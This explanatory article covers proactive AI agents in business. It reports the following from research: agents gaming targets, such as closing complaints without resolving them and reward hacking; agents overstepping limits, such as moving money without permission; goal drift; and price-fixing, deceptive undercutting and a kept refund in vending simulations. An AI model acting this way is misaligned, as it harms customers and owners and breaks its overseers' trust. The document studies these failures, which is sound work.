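# Proactive AI agents in business automation and the limits of overseeing many of them

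## What proactive business agents are and where they came from

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write ordinary language) to choose and carry out actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. Many agents act only on request, but a proactive agent also acts in response to events, schedules or its own observations, for example by reordering stock or chasing a supplier. Companies have begun to use proactive agents in purchasing, customer service, IT and other departments, often several at a time. The word "agent" has no settled definition. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, notes that some authors apply it to any component that turns a prompt into a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over what happens next.

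An agent's trigger is the event, time or observation that wakes it and makes it consider acting, such as an incoming e-mail, midnight or a falling stock count. In a feedback loop, an agent acts, observes a measured result and changes its next action accordingly. Agents in the same company usually read and change some of the same records, such as a stock database, and these records are their shared state. Oversight is people's ability to know what agents are doing, judge it and stop or correct it in time. A manager who only learns on Friday that an agent bought the wrong goods on Monday had no oversight of the purchase.

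### One late delivery, handled three ways

A hypothetical wholesaler sells catering supplies to restaurants and hotels. On Monday morning, a supplier emails that 400 cases of paper cups due on Tuesday won't arrive until Friday. The warehouse has two days' supply left, and eleven customers have orders that depend on the delivery.

A fixed workflow handles this with steps that a person wrote in advance. The steps may branch, but no model composes them while the process runs. The wholesaler's workflow might update the expected date in the stock database and notify every affected customer, in seconds and the same way every time. All eleven customers get the same standard notice, including a hotel with a wedding on Wednesday and a café with a month's supply of cups in its cellar. If the supplier put the new date in the body of an email but the workflow reads only a web form, nothing happens until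 somebody notices.

An assistant can read the e-mail in whatever form it comes, but it acts only when asked. A purchasing clerk has to see the message first, then ask which orders it affects, and then ask for drafts to the customers. The assistant may well find the wedding in the order notes. Commercial products labeled "copilot" mostly work this way. Weber found that the term denotes software that operates a host application while the user confirms each step.

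The e-mail itself triggers a proactive agent. The agent reads it, checks stock and open orders, and finds that two customers will run short before Friday. It asks a second supplier for a price, orders 60 cases for Wednesday and writes to the two customers. The clerk may first learn of this from a log in the afternoon. By then the wholesaler may have paid double for the 60 cases to supply a customer who would gladly have waited. Somebody chose the workflow's response months earlier, and the clerk using the assistant chose one on the spot. Here the agent makes the choice, and any human judgement comes afterwards.

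A proactive agent differs from a workflow in that nobody has specified in advance what should follow the trigger, or whether anything should. Both can start from events or schedules and run unattended.

### From workflow software to negotiating agents

Businesses automated their processes long before language models. In the workflow systems of the 1990s, designers listed every activity in a process, every path through it and the conditions for taking each path, and an engine executed the list. Robotic process automation, a later technique, operates existing programs through their screens as a clerk would, so companies don't have to rebuild old systems. Its scripts are also usually fixed sequences of steps.

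Meanwhile, computer scientists were working on software that would take the initiative. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) surveyed the field and named four properties of an agent. Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention, and social ability means interacting with other agents and possibly with people. Reactivity means responding to changes in the environment in good time, and pro-activeness means taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal. By this test, a rule that reorders cups whenever the count falls below 100 is only reactive. Their example of a proactive agent was a digital assistant that learns a conference has accepted a paper and starts looking into travel without being asked. They would not claim that such systems were imminent, although one consultancy had forecast an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000.

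Jennings brought the idea to business software through ADEPT (Advanced Decision Environment for Process Tasks), a British project whose partners included the research laboratories of British Telecom (BT). An early paper, *Agent-Based Business Process Management* (1996), described how ADEPT was applied to BT's process for quoting customers a price for network services. The project began as a response to problems with workflow software. In *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management*, Jennings, Norman and colleagues granted that such software worked well for simple processes, but objected that designers had to foresee every deviation and that many systems did not use the content of the information passing through them.

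Their remedy was to make each department an agent with control over its own resources. An agent that needed a service from another had to negotiate for it, and the two exchanged offers until they reached a service-level agreement, a contract that could include a penalty for failure. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes the result at BT, where nine agents prepared a quote: one for sales, two for customer handling in London and Edinburgh, one each for network design, legal advice and site surveys, and three for outside firms that competed to vet customers. If a network designer became unavailable, the design agent first tried to reschedule that person's jobs within its existing agreements. If it couldn't, it reopened negotiations before the deadline passed, accepting a penalty if necessary.

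It is hard to say how much better the BT system was than a conventional one. It was a prototype, and field trials of a modified version were still to come. The team made no quantitative comparison because building a realistic rival would have taken several person-years. The case study is more informative about the difficulties people had with the agents. Users could not determine why the system had or had not done something, because much of its activity took place in the agents' negotiations. Even the designers had difficulty following it. It was also unclear how anyone could audit the system or who should take the blame for a bad result. The team responded by adding a "visualizer", an agent that collected messages from the others and displayed the state of the process, in business terms for ordinary users and as message traffic for designers. After watching designers work, the team was convinced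 that such a tool was essential, though they had no experiment to measure its benefit.

The design paper also described two drawbacks that do not depend on 1990s technology. Delegating work to agents gives managers a more fragmented view of the process and makes it harder to guarantee limits on the whole process, such as total time or budget.

### What language models changed

ADEPT's agents could handle only what their designers had described for them. Every service needed a specification in a special language, departments that stored the same information in different forms needed translations between them, and the negotiation strategies needed a lot of tuning. A language model removes much of this preparation. It can read the supplier's message about the cups as written, and its instructions can be a page of ordinary English.

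A language model by itself produces only text, so it needs tools to act. In Weber's account, the model writes a call to a tool, such as a stock look-up, and fills in the item number. The surrounding software, which holds the passwords, runs the call and can return the result to the model. The model then evaluates that result, picks another tool and continues until it judges the task complete. Engineers call this a reason-and-act loop. Makers of workflow and robotic process automation platforms have added blocks that invoke agents, so the same process often combines old and new methods. For example, a fixed sequence of steps may receive a customer's e-mail and pass it to an agent, which drafts the reply.

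This flexibility makes agents less predictable than fixed workflows, which a person can read in full before they run. An agent in a reason-and-act loop chooses its steps as it goes, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can substantially alter the prompt's effect.

The ADEPT team already saw a benefit in using feedback from earlier runs to guide an agent's choices. *Adaptive Workflow Intelligence* (Viswambaran, 2026) tested a current version of this idea, in which a system perceives the state of a process, decides, acts and then compares the outcome with what it expected. In a simulated company workflow whose conditions shifted abruptly, adaptive methods recovered faster than static automation and stayed within the policy rules. The extra step of reflecting on outcomes added only a modest gain in stability. Delays and exceptions in a real company may be less orderly than those in the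 simulation.

### The wholesaler and its four agents

Suppose the catering wholesaler runs four proactive agents under one operations manager. The limits and targets below are invented, but the jobs are ordinary.

| Agent | Trigger | Tools | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agent | An item falls below its reorder level, or a delivery arrives or runs late | Read and correct the stock database; reserve goods; send reorder requests | 98% of ordered items available |
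| Purchasing agent | A reorder request or a supplier's message | E-mail suppliers; compare quotes; place orders up to £5,000 | Lowest delivered cost per unit |
| Pricing agent | Every night, and whenever a competitor's price changes | Read sales and stock; change prices by up to 10% | Highest weekly sales |
| Customer-service agent | A customer's message or a changed delivery date | Read orders and stock; send e-mails; give credits up to £100 | Most enquiries closed within a day |

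All four agents read the stock database, so it is the most important part of their shared state. If the stock agent records 500 cases of cups when the shelves hold 50, the purchasing agent will not buy, the pricing agent may cut the price, and the customer-service agent will promise cups that do not exist. The operations manager has other duties, but also approves purchases above the limit, reads the agents' logs and can suspend any of them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) mathematically model a similar setting, in which a procurement manager has several agents, each busy with a different purchase, that compete for the manager's attention when they have questions.

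The last column lists proxy measures, which are numbers that stand in for what the company wants. The wholesaler's owners want customers who come back and a profit at the end of the year. An agent cannot look up either of those on a given day, so each agent works towards a number that it can look up.

### How far companies had gone by late 2026

A company with four such agents would be ahead of most of its industry. US wholesale trade remains below the national average in its use of AI of any kind, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Nationally, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same Census survey. Weighted by employment, the figure was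 32%, because large firms adopt more. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics put the share at about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees in June 2026, and only 10% of those users reported using AI extensively.

Those figures cover all kinds of AI, including chatbots and image generators. Official numbers on agents are scarce and old. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey of 3,500 businesses for the UK's technology ministry, found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those users had agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The interviews ended in May 2025, and the share has very probably risen since.

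The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), is the best recent source that separates trying agents from running them at scale. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year before. Another 33% were experimenting or running pilots. At smaller organisations, the share scaling agents hardly changed, at 22%, while 37% were still trying them out.

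A company that is "scaling" agents may be doing so in only one department. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the survey's three highest figures by function, with 12% of respondents reporting agents at scale in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Supply chain and inventory management, where the wholesaler's stock agent would belong, was therefore in single digits. A survey by Genpact, a business-services company with an interest in the market, found a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% described their use as broad and consistent across functions.

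None of these percentages measures the use of proactive agents specifically. McKinsey's definition requires a system to plan and execute several steps autonomously, which an agent that waits for a request can also do. Estimates also depend heavily on survey method. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared US surveys from late 2025 and found estimates of AI adoption ranging from 18%, in a count of firms, to 78%, in a different survey weighted by employment. Many large companies probably now use some agents for regular work, and most smaller ones probably do not. Nobody appears to have measured how many of those agents start work on their own.

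In the DSIT survey, 84% of the businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking, but the great majority of them used it to process or generate text, which a person can read before it has any effect. The operations manager at the wholesaler has a harder job, because the agents there have often acted before there is anything to read. This raises the questions of whether the agents pursue what the company wants or only the numbers in their instructions, and whether the people responsible for them can tell.

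## How an agent decides to act without being asked

A proactive agent goes through much the same steps each time a trigger activates it. It gathers context, estimates whether anyone needs something done, and then acts, suggests something, asks a question or stays silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, treats that last step as a single choice among four options. When the wholesaler's purchasing agent reads that the paper cups are late, it can order replacements, draft an order for the clerk to approve, ask the clerk whether the customers can wait, or do nothing for now.

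A proactive agent must be able to choose not to act. Tang and colleagues therefore don't count a preset daily reminder as proactive, though a timer can still start a proactive agent, as it does the wholesaler's pricing agent every night.

### What wakes an agent

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers by source: a request the user has already made, an outside event, or a review the agent carries out on its own. A request can trigger extra work if, for example, an agent preparing a quote notices that the customer's last invoice is overdue. The wholesaler's agents rely mainly on events and reviews.

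Somebody has to choose how often to run reviews. Each one costs money, because a language model has to read the recent history even when there is nothing to do. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a desktop assistant that checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. A nightly review would be far cheaper, but the wholesaler has only two days' supply of cups and would use up one day's worth before the agent found out about the delay.

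An event-driven design avoids most of these checks by running the agent only when something changes. Engineers can also use a simple check to decide whether to run a more demanding one. For example, in *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that keeps low-power sensors running all the time and uses them to decide when to record more video.

Event triggers miss problems where nothing has happened. A supplier who never confirms an order, for example, sends no message and changes no record. An agent can detect that the confirmation is overdue only by checking the time, so a practical system usually needs both event triggers and time triggers.

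The situation can also change while the agent is working. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A simple agent of this kind looks at the screen, acts, waits for a fixed time and looks again. In the new design, a dialog box or an error message interrupts the agent's reasoning. The software also checks that the target is still valid just before each action, then waits for the screen to stop changing afterwards. A purchasing agent needs a similar check just before it acts, since the supplier may write again while the agent is comparing quotes to say that the cups will come on Tuesday after all.

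### A live graph of company records

In most companies, the facts that make an event important are spread over several systems. *Context Graphs for Proactive Enterprise Agents* (Kumar, 2026) proposes joining them in a graph that stays up to date. Each node is a record, such as a task, person, contract or customer, and each link is a relationship, such as "assigned to" or "depends on". Whenever a record changes, the software logs the old value, the new value and the time.

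The software then tests the records against rules that people have written. One rule fires when a contract will expire within seven days, another when a task has been blocked for more than 24 hours. When a rule fires, the software collects everything within two links of the affected record. Suppose the wholesaler's graph links deliveries to items, items to orders and orders to customers. Starting from the late delivery, the software would collect the cups and the eleven orders, including the note about the wedding. The customer records are three links away, so it would miss any note there, such as one saying that the café keeps a month's supply in its cellar.

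Next, the software scores the finding for each person it might concern. Urgency makes up 35% of the score, the person's connection to the record 30%, the fit with the person's role 20%, and confidence in the data and the rule 15%. The software drops findings that score below 0.45 and sends each person at most the top five. It uses a language model only to write the notifications. The software then sends nothing more about the same record for four hours unless the problem gets worse.

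The owner of a record gets the maximum value for connection, and Kumar's three example rules all have a severity of at least 0.8 out of 1. With those values, the owner's score is always above 0.6, however distant the deadline. The handwritten rules, rather than the score, therefore determine almost everything the owner hears about.

Kumar tested the design on data for three synthetic companies, covering contracts, technical incidents and sales, with 200 simulated changes in each. Experts judged 83% of the top five notifications worth acting on and 11% irrelevant or out of date. Notifications arrived in under 30 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for a system that waited for a question. But the 47 minutes is the average time until a user next asked something, so it is weak evidence of either system's quality.

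Kumar's software only notifies people. If the last step instead started an agent with purchasing tools, the same change in a record could lead to an order, and the order would change other records, which might start more agents. A false alarm would then make the business pay for goods it didn't need, rather than briefly distract someone.

### The threshold for acting

An agent can rarely be certain that anyone needs its help. Researchers still build on a rule for this situation that Horvitz (1999) set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each e-mail as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled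 in an appointment.

Under Horvitz's rule, an agent acts only when acting has a higher expected utility than not acting. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. There are four outcomes, since the agent either acts or doesn't, and the user either needs the action or doesn't.

Only two differences between these outcomes matter. Call the first the gain, *B*: how much better acting is than doing nothing when somebody needs the action. Call the second the loss, *L*: how much worse acting is than doing nothing when nobody needs it. If *p* is the probability that somebody needs the action, the expected advantage of acting is

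*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

The agent should be indifferent when this is zero, which happens when *p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *L*. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Suppose that ordering replacement cups gains the wholesaler 10 if the customers need them and loses it 30 if they would have waited. The agent should order only if the probability that the customers need the cups exceeds the threshold of 30 / (30 + 10), or 0.75. At a probability of 0.8, ordering has an expected gain of 8 − 6 = 2. At 0.7, it has an expected loss of 9 − 7 = 2, so the agent should hold back even though the customers probably need the cups.

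Irreversible actions have larger losses, so they need higher thresholds. The figures below are invented, and the gain is always 10.

| Action | Loss if nobody needed it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Order cups that the supplier will take back for a small fee | 5 | 0.33 |
| Order cups at double the price, with no returns | 30 | 0.75 |
| Order cups printed with one customer's name | 90 | 0.90 |
| End the contract with the late supplier | 990 | 0.99 |

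The threshold also changes with circumstances. Horvitz noted that an interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. For the hotel with the wedding on Wednesday, the gain from replacement cups might be 90 instead of 10. With a loss of 30, the threshold falls to 0.25.

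### Asking, waiting and hard limits

Horvitz added a third option, which is to ask the user. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it also gains less than doing what the user wanted. Suppose that asking the clerk gains only 8 if the customers need the cups, because waiting for an answer takes time, and loses 2 if they don't. The agent should then stay silent below a probability of 0.2, ask between 0.2 and about 0.93, and order the cups above that. Without the option of asking, it would order above 0.75. These figures assume that the clerk is free to answer, and a question does more harm when it interrupts a busy person.

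Tang and colleagues point out that waiting has value too, because an agent that stays silent now can still act later, with more information. If the second supplier takes orders until three o'clock, the purchasing agent loses little by waiting until noon to see whether the customers reply. Tang and colleagues also show why a high probability of need doesn't by itself justify acting. The agent may be 95% sure that the hotel needs cups, but buying them gains nothing if the only ones on offer don't fit the hotel's dispensers.

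A more serious weakness of the threshold formula is that the threshold stays below 1 however large the possible loss, so a sufficiently confident agent would take any action. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit rather than as another factor to weigh. Their model first removes every action that nobody has authorised or that has too high a chance of severe loss, and the agent then compares the expected values of the remaining actions. For example, the wholesaler's purchasing agent may place orders up to £5,000, so it cannot place one for £6,000 even if it is certain that the company needs the goods, but it can ask the operations manager for permission.

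In this model, the agent also cannot infer permission from behaviour, and only an explicit and verified grant changes what it may do. For example, a clerk who has accepted the last ten draft orders has not authorised the agent to send the eleventh.

### Two kinds of error

An agent that decides for itself whether to act can make two kinds of mistake. It can do nothing when somebody needed help, or it can do something that nobody needed. Researchers measure missed needs with recall, the share of needs that the agent responded to, and unwanted actions with precision, the share of the agent's interventions that somebody needed.

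Many tests combine precision and recall in one number, F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose 80 situations in a month call for action, and an agent acts 100 times, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. A more cautious agent acts 64 times, 48 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall 0.60, so it has the same F1.

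The second agent is much better for the wholesaler. If each good order gains 10 and each bad one loses 30, the first agent earns 600 on its good orders and loses 1,200 on its bad ones. The second earns 480 and loses 480, so it breaks even. F1 counts a missed need and an unwanted action as equally bad, but here an unwanted action loses three times as much as a wanted one earns, so a company that chooses agents by F1 alone could easily pick the wrong one.

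### What tests have found

In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) gave models the narrow task of keeping a person's timetable up to date by reading that person's chat messages. A language model generated the 1,249 chats, which included changes of plan, irrelevant messages and several conversations at once. At each step the agent could add, change or delete an event, or leave the timetable alone.

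The models intervened far too often. DeepSeek-V3.2 made changes at 96.5% of the steps where none were needed, and missed 21.9% of the steps that did need a change. GPT-5.1 made unneeded changes at only 24.0% of the steps that needed none, but it got just 26.7% of timetables completely right, compared with 90.5% for people. That standard is strict, because a single wrong detail makes the whole timetable count as wrong. GPT-5.1 handled more than half of the individual events correctly, but some of its mistakes would still matter in an office. For example, when a user said he would no longer attend an activity, it removed his name from the list of participants but left the activity in his timetable.

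Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to consider first whether any response was necessary also greatly reduced its unneeded changes.

In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, ProactiveStream, from 4,539 real events recorded from participants in a fitness study, homes with motion sensors and public software projects. Three people labelled every event and, after settling their disagreements, identified 729 moments at which an agent should have offered low-risk help. The agents went through the events in order and had to decide whether to offer help at each one before seeing the next.

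The best system reached an F1 of 52.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three versions of the same model. With the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, F1 ranged from 58.6% on the fitness data to 69.3% on the home data. The system stored recent events, daily summaries and habits, such as a regular evening walk, and it relied on a habit only after confirming that it had held on at least three days.

The software projects show how such a score comes about. They contained 1,459 events, 174 of which called for help. The best system, which used Luna, responded to about 90% of those 174, but it also intervened on 18% of the other 1,285. That amounts to about 156 wanted interventions and 230 unwanted ones, a precision of only 40%. At that precision, an agent helps overall only if an unwanted action does less than two-thirds as much harm as a wanted one does good. This may well be true of suggestions that a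 programmer can ignore, but it would not be true of the cups.

Some of those 230 offers were probably less bad than they sound. The labels mark the first moment when help became justified, so a sensible offer made a little early or late counts as unwanted. When a separate team labelled a sample, the system's scores on it fell for the homes and the software projects, so people evidently disagree about when help is justified.

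Horvitz's threshold can't fix this unless the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it rates as 80% likely turn out to be real. In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. With an ordinary small model, a threshold calculated from how harmful each of the two errors is gave an F1 of 46.8%, because the model missed most of the cases where the user needed help. A plain cutoff of 0.5 gave 80.7%. The full method reached 86.6% after the team trained the model to estimate how likely the user was to need and accept help, and corrected its remaining over- or underconfidence. A company that carefully calculates its threshold may therefore do worse than one that guesses if the agent's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

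The probabilities are hard to check in use because the evidence is one-sided. Tang and colleagues note that an agent sees the user reject a poor suggestion, but doesn't learn whether the user wanted help when it stays silent.

A model other than a language model can also estimate the probability. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on a graph linking a user's actions to the files, applications and web pages involved. It takes 11 milliseconds to evaluate an event and calls a language model only when help seems worthwhile. It ranked events better than the two language models trained for the same job, which took 40 and 79 milliseconds, though both were small by current standards. When the team used it to decide when to call each of 14 language models, F1 rose by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

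Better timing accounted for less than half of that improvement. When the team removed the trigger and let the language models respond to every event, with everything else unchanged, F1 fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the files and pages that the small model had picked out with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points. The small model was also still weak at recognising when to keep quiet. Given one event that called for silence and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The study provides good evidence that cheap triggers reduce cost and delay, but much weaker evidence that they solve the problem of unwanted help.

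All of these tests judge whether an agent should have acted, and most also judge what it proposed, but they are less informative about how far it should have gone. Oh and colleagues distinguish preparing work in the background, suggesting it for review, and carrying it out. They gave 30 participants scenarios in which an agent went further than the person wanted, or not far enough. Trust dropped sharply after one such mismatch, even when the result was correct, and it did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the person's preferred behavior. The participants were reacting to scenarios rather than to months of working with an agent, but the results suggest that the clerk might object to an order for exactly the right cups simply because the agent placed it without asking.

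The same team tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software on simulated days of work. An agent's skill at the tasks was only weakly related to whether it acted at the right time, or did as much as the user wanted and no more. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be better at judging when not to act.

### Small error rates and many agents

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 40 decisions a day, and 2% of those decisions lead to an unwanted action. That is 40 unwanted actions out of 2,000 decisions every day. Halving the error rate would still leave 20, and getting down to one a day would require an error rate of 0.05%. With the wholesaler's gain of 10 per good action and loss of 30 per unwanted one, the company needs 120 good actions a day to offset the 40 unwanted ones.

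An error rate of 2% is also lower than the leading systems achieved in these tests. Even with the strongest model, the best system on ProactiveStream intervened on 7.5% of the home events that called for nothing, and on higher shares in the other two settings. At 7.5%, the 50 agents would produce up to 150 unwanted actions a day. A company can reduce unwanted actions by setting higher thresholds, especially for actions that are hard to undo, but the agents will then miss more needs.

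Forty is also only an average. If the agents read the same wrong stock figure, many of them can make the same mistake within minutes, so a week with few mistakes may not predict the next. Missed needs add up in the same way but are harder to find than unwanted orders, which leave invoices. A decision to do nothing leaves no record unless the company has its agents log those decisions too.

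## How feedback can turn a business target into unintended behaviour

Horvitz's rule for when to act requires an estimate of how much an action gains or loses. A business agent often bases that estimate on its earlier results, which creates a feedback loop. The company sets a target, the agent acts, some system measures the result, the agent stores a lesson, and the lesson changes the next action.

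The loop can go wrong even when every step works as designed. The wholesaler's pricing agent has to maximise weekly sales and may change a price by up to 10% at a time. If it lowers the price of paper cups, which cost the wholesaler £40 a case, and sales rise, it records that price cuts work and makes another cut the following week. The figures are invented.

| Week | Price per case | Cases sold | Weekly sales | Profit on cups |
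|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50.00 | 100 | £5,000 | £1,000 |
| 2 | £45.00 | 115 | £5,175 | £575 |
| 3 | £40.50 | 132 | £5,346 | £66 |
| 4 | £36.45 | 152 | £5,540 | −£540 |

The agent has raised sales every week and stayed within its limit, which applies to each change, not to the total. By week four the wholesaler loses £3.55 on every case. The loop won't correct this by itself, because none of its steps measures profit.

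### Where an agent keeps its lessons

Retraining stores lessons in a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model's developer usually does this, and it affects everyone who uses the new version. An agent can also learn while its weights stay the same. Before each decision it reads its context, the text of its instructions, recent messages, results and any notes it has kept. A note that price cuts raise sales can change the agent's behaviour at its next decision. The note affects only agents that read it, and a manager can find and delete it.

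In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues call the harmful form of this second kind of learning in-context reward hacking. It happens when an agent uses feedback during its work to do better on its objective and causes harmful side effects in the process. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to get more engagement, and the posts became more toxic. In another example, an agent trying to pay an invoice got an error because the account held too little money, so it moved money from other accounts without permission. Developers have since replaced the models used in this work several times, but the mechanism requires only an agent that reads its own results.

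### Goodhart's law and its limits

The wholesaler's customer-service agent has to close most enquiries within a day. Suppose 100 complaints arrive in a week, and 30 of them need an answer from a supplier, which takes three days. The agent scores 70% if it leaves those 30 open, but 100% if it sends apologies and marks them as closed. If 15 of those customers write again, the system counts their messages as new complaints, which the agent can close just as quickly, bringing its total to 115 out of 115.

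This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A measure such as the number of closed complaints tracks what the company wants only as long as people close complaints by solving them, but a target rewards closing them by any means. If solving a complaint takes 20 minutes and closing it with an apology takes one, an agent that compares closures per hour will rate the apology 20 times higher.

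A measure can mislead an agent even when there is no shortcut. If the pricing agent tries 20 prices for a week each and keeps the one with the highest sales, it will tend to pick a price that had a lucky week, perhaps because a trade fair was in town. Sales at that price will probably fall the week after.

Goodhart's law does not always hold, though. A target does little harm if the only ways to raise the number also serve the company. The wholesaler could count a complaint as closed only when the customer confirms it. Apologies would then no longer help the agent meet its target, though it might pester customers for confirmations. Even when a shortcut exists, an agent may not take it. The law also does not predict how soon or how badly a measure will fail. A company using a proxy measure can also track a second number that gets worse when an agent takes the obvious shortcut, such as profit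 per case or the share of customers who complain twice.

### Bad targets, pressure, drift and plain error

Suppose the operations manager discovers that the customer-service agent has been closing complaints without resolving them. The target may be bad because it gives credit for any closure, in which case a more capable agent would only close more complaints this way. Or the agent may have acted under pressure, breaking an instruction not to close unresolved complaints because it couldn't reach the target honestly. It may have drifted, resolving complaints properly in its first month and then gradually stopping, although its instructions never changed. It may also have made an error, such as misreading a supplier's e-mail and concluding that the replacement cups had arrived.

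To find the cause of unintended behaviour, a manager can first compare the agent's score with its actual results. A bad target, or pressure to meet one, tends to produce good scores but bad results, while an error often makes both worse. The manager can test for pressure by lowering the target while keeping the rule, and for drift by restarting the agent with the same instructions and an empty history. Comparing what the agent did with the information it had at the time usually reveals an error. In practice, these causes overlap, and an agent under pressure can also make mistakes.

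### Tests of pressure and drift

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether performance targets lead agents to break ethical, legal or safety constraints. Each task takes several steps and ties the agent's performance to a key performance indicator, a number managers use to judge results. Every task has two versions. One orders the agent to achieve the outcome. The other only pressures it to improve the indicator, so any decision to break a constraint is the agent's own.

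Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at or above 25%. Models often judged their own actions unethical when asked about them later, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the violations. The tasks were designed to make a target conflict with a constraint, so 25% is not an estimate of how often agents break rules in ordinary office work. The range is more informative because it shows that the choice of model matters a great deal. At least one model never broke a constraint under the same targets.

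Changing the pressure while keeping the rule the same gives more direct evidence about the cause. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) does this with tasks that contain explicit limits, such as a budget or a forbidden tool. Its scale for grading the agent's reasoning includes a stage before any violation, when the agent considers breaking the rule or looks for loopholes. In a control case from a closely related study, *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent under low pressure found that it couldn't finish its task without breaking a safety constraint, and refused. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an agent doesn't always break a constraint when it can't finish the task otherwise.

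In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues measured how far agents drifted from their original goal when the environment offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to the first. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Every agent tended to drift more when a long task required it to adapt and something in the environment pushed it towards a different goal. This seemed to be partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from their own history as it grew longer.

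*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested more recent models in a stock-trading simulation, where they had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. The models mostly kept to this goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. A company could easily create the same situation by upgrading an agent's model and keeping its old notes. Deleting the notes would avoid the problem, but it would also lose any useful lessons they contained.

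### A simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has studied the whole loop over a much longer period. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The model can keep notes, and a simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried a real version in its office, called Project Vend.

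The target is deliberately simple, so that it is clear what agents should optimise. Andon Labs instructs them to maximise profits and tells them that only the bank balance at the end of the year will count. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can e-mail and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

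Some agents soon began to fix prices. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated with competitors until bottled water cost $3, and deliberately sent these rivals to expensive suppliers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that the same model agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

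In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed in a vending-machine simulation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each bottled drink cost them $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). By giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, it could attract its competitors' customers. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same game, adds that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price, but declined to report Sol to the simulated head office. Sol then complained to head office and demanded a penalty for Opus. Head office sent the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened.

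These agents understood their task well enough to make and exploit an agreement, so incompetence is a poor explanation. The target left out almost everything else that a real owner would care about. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States and many other countries, but the bank balance in the simulation includes no fines and no damage to the company's name. (Groups of agents can also break rules that each would keep alone, which is a separate problem.)

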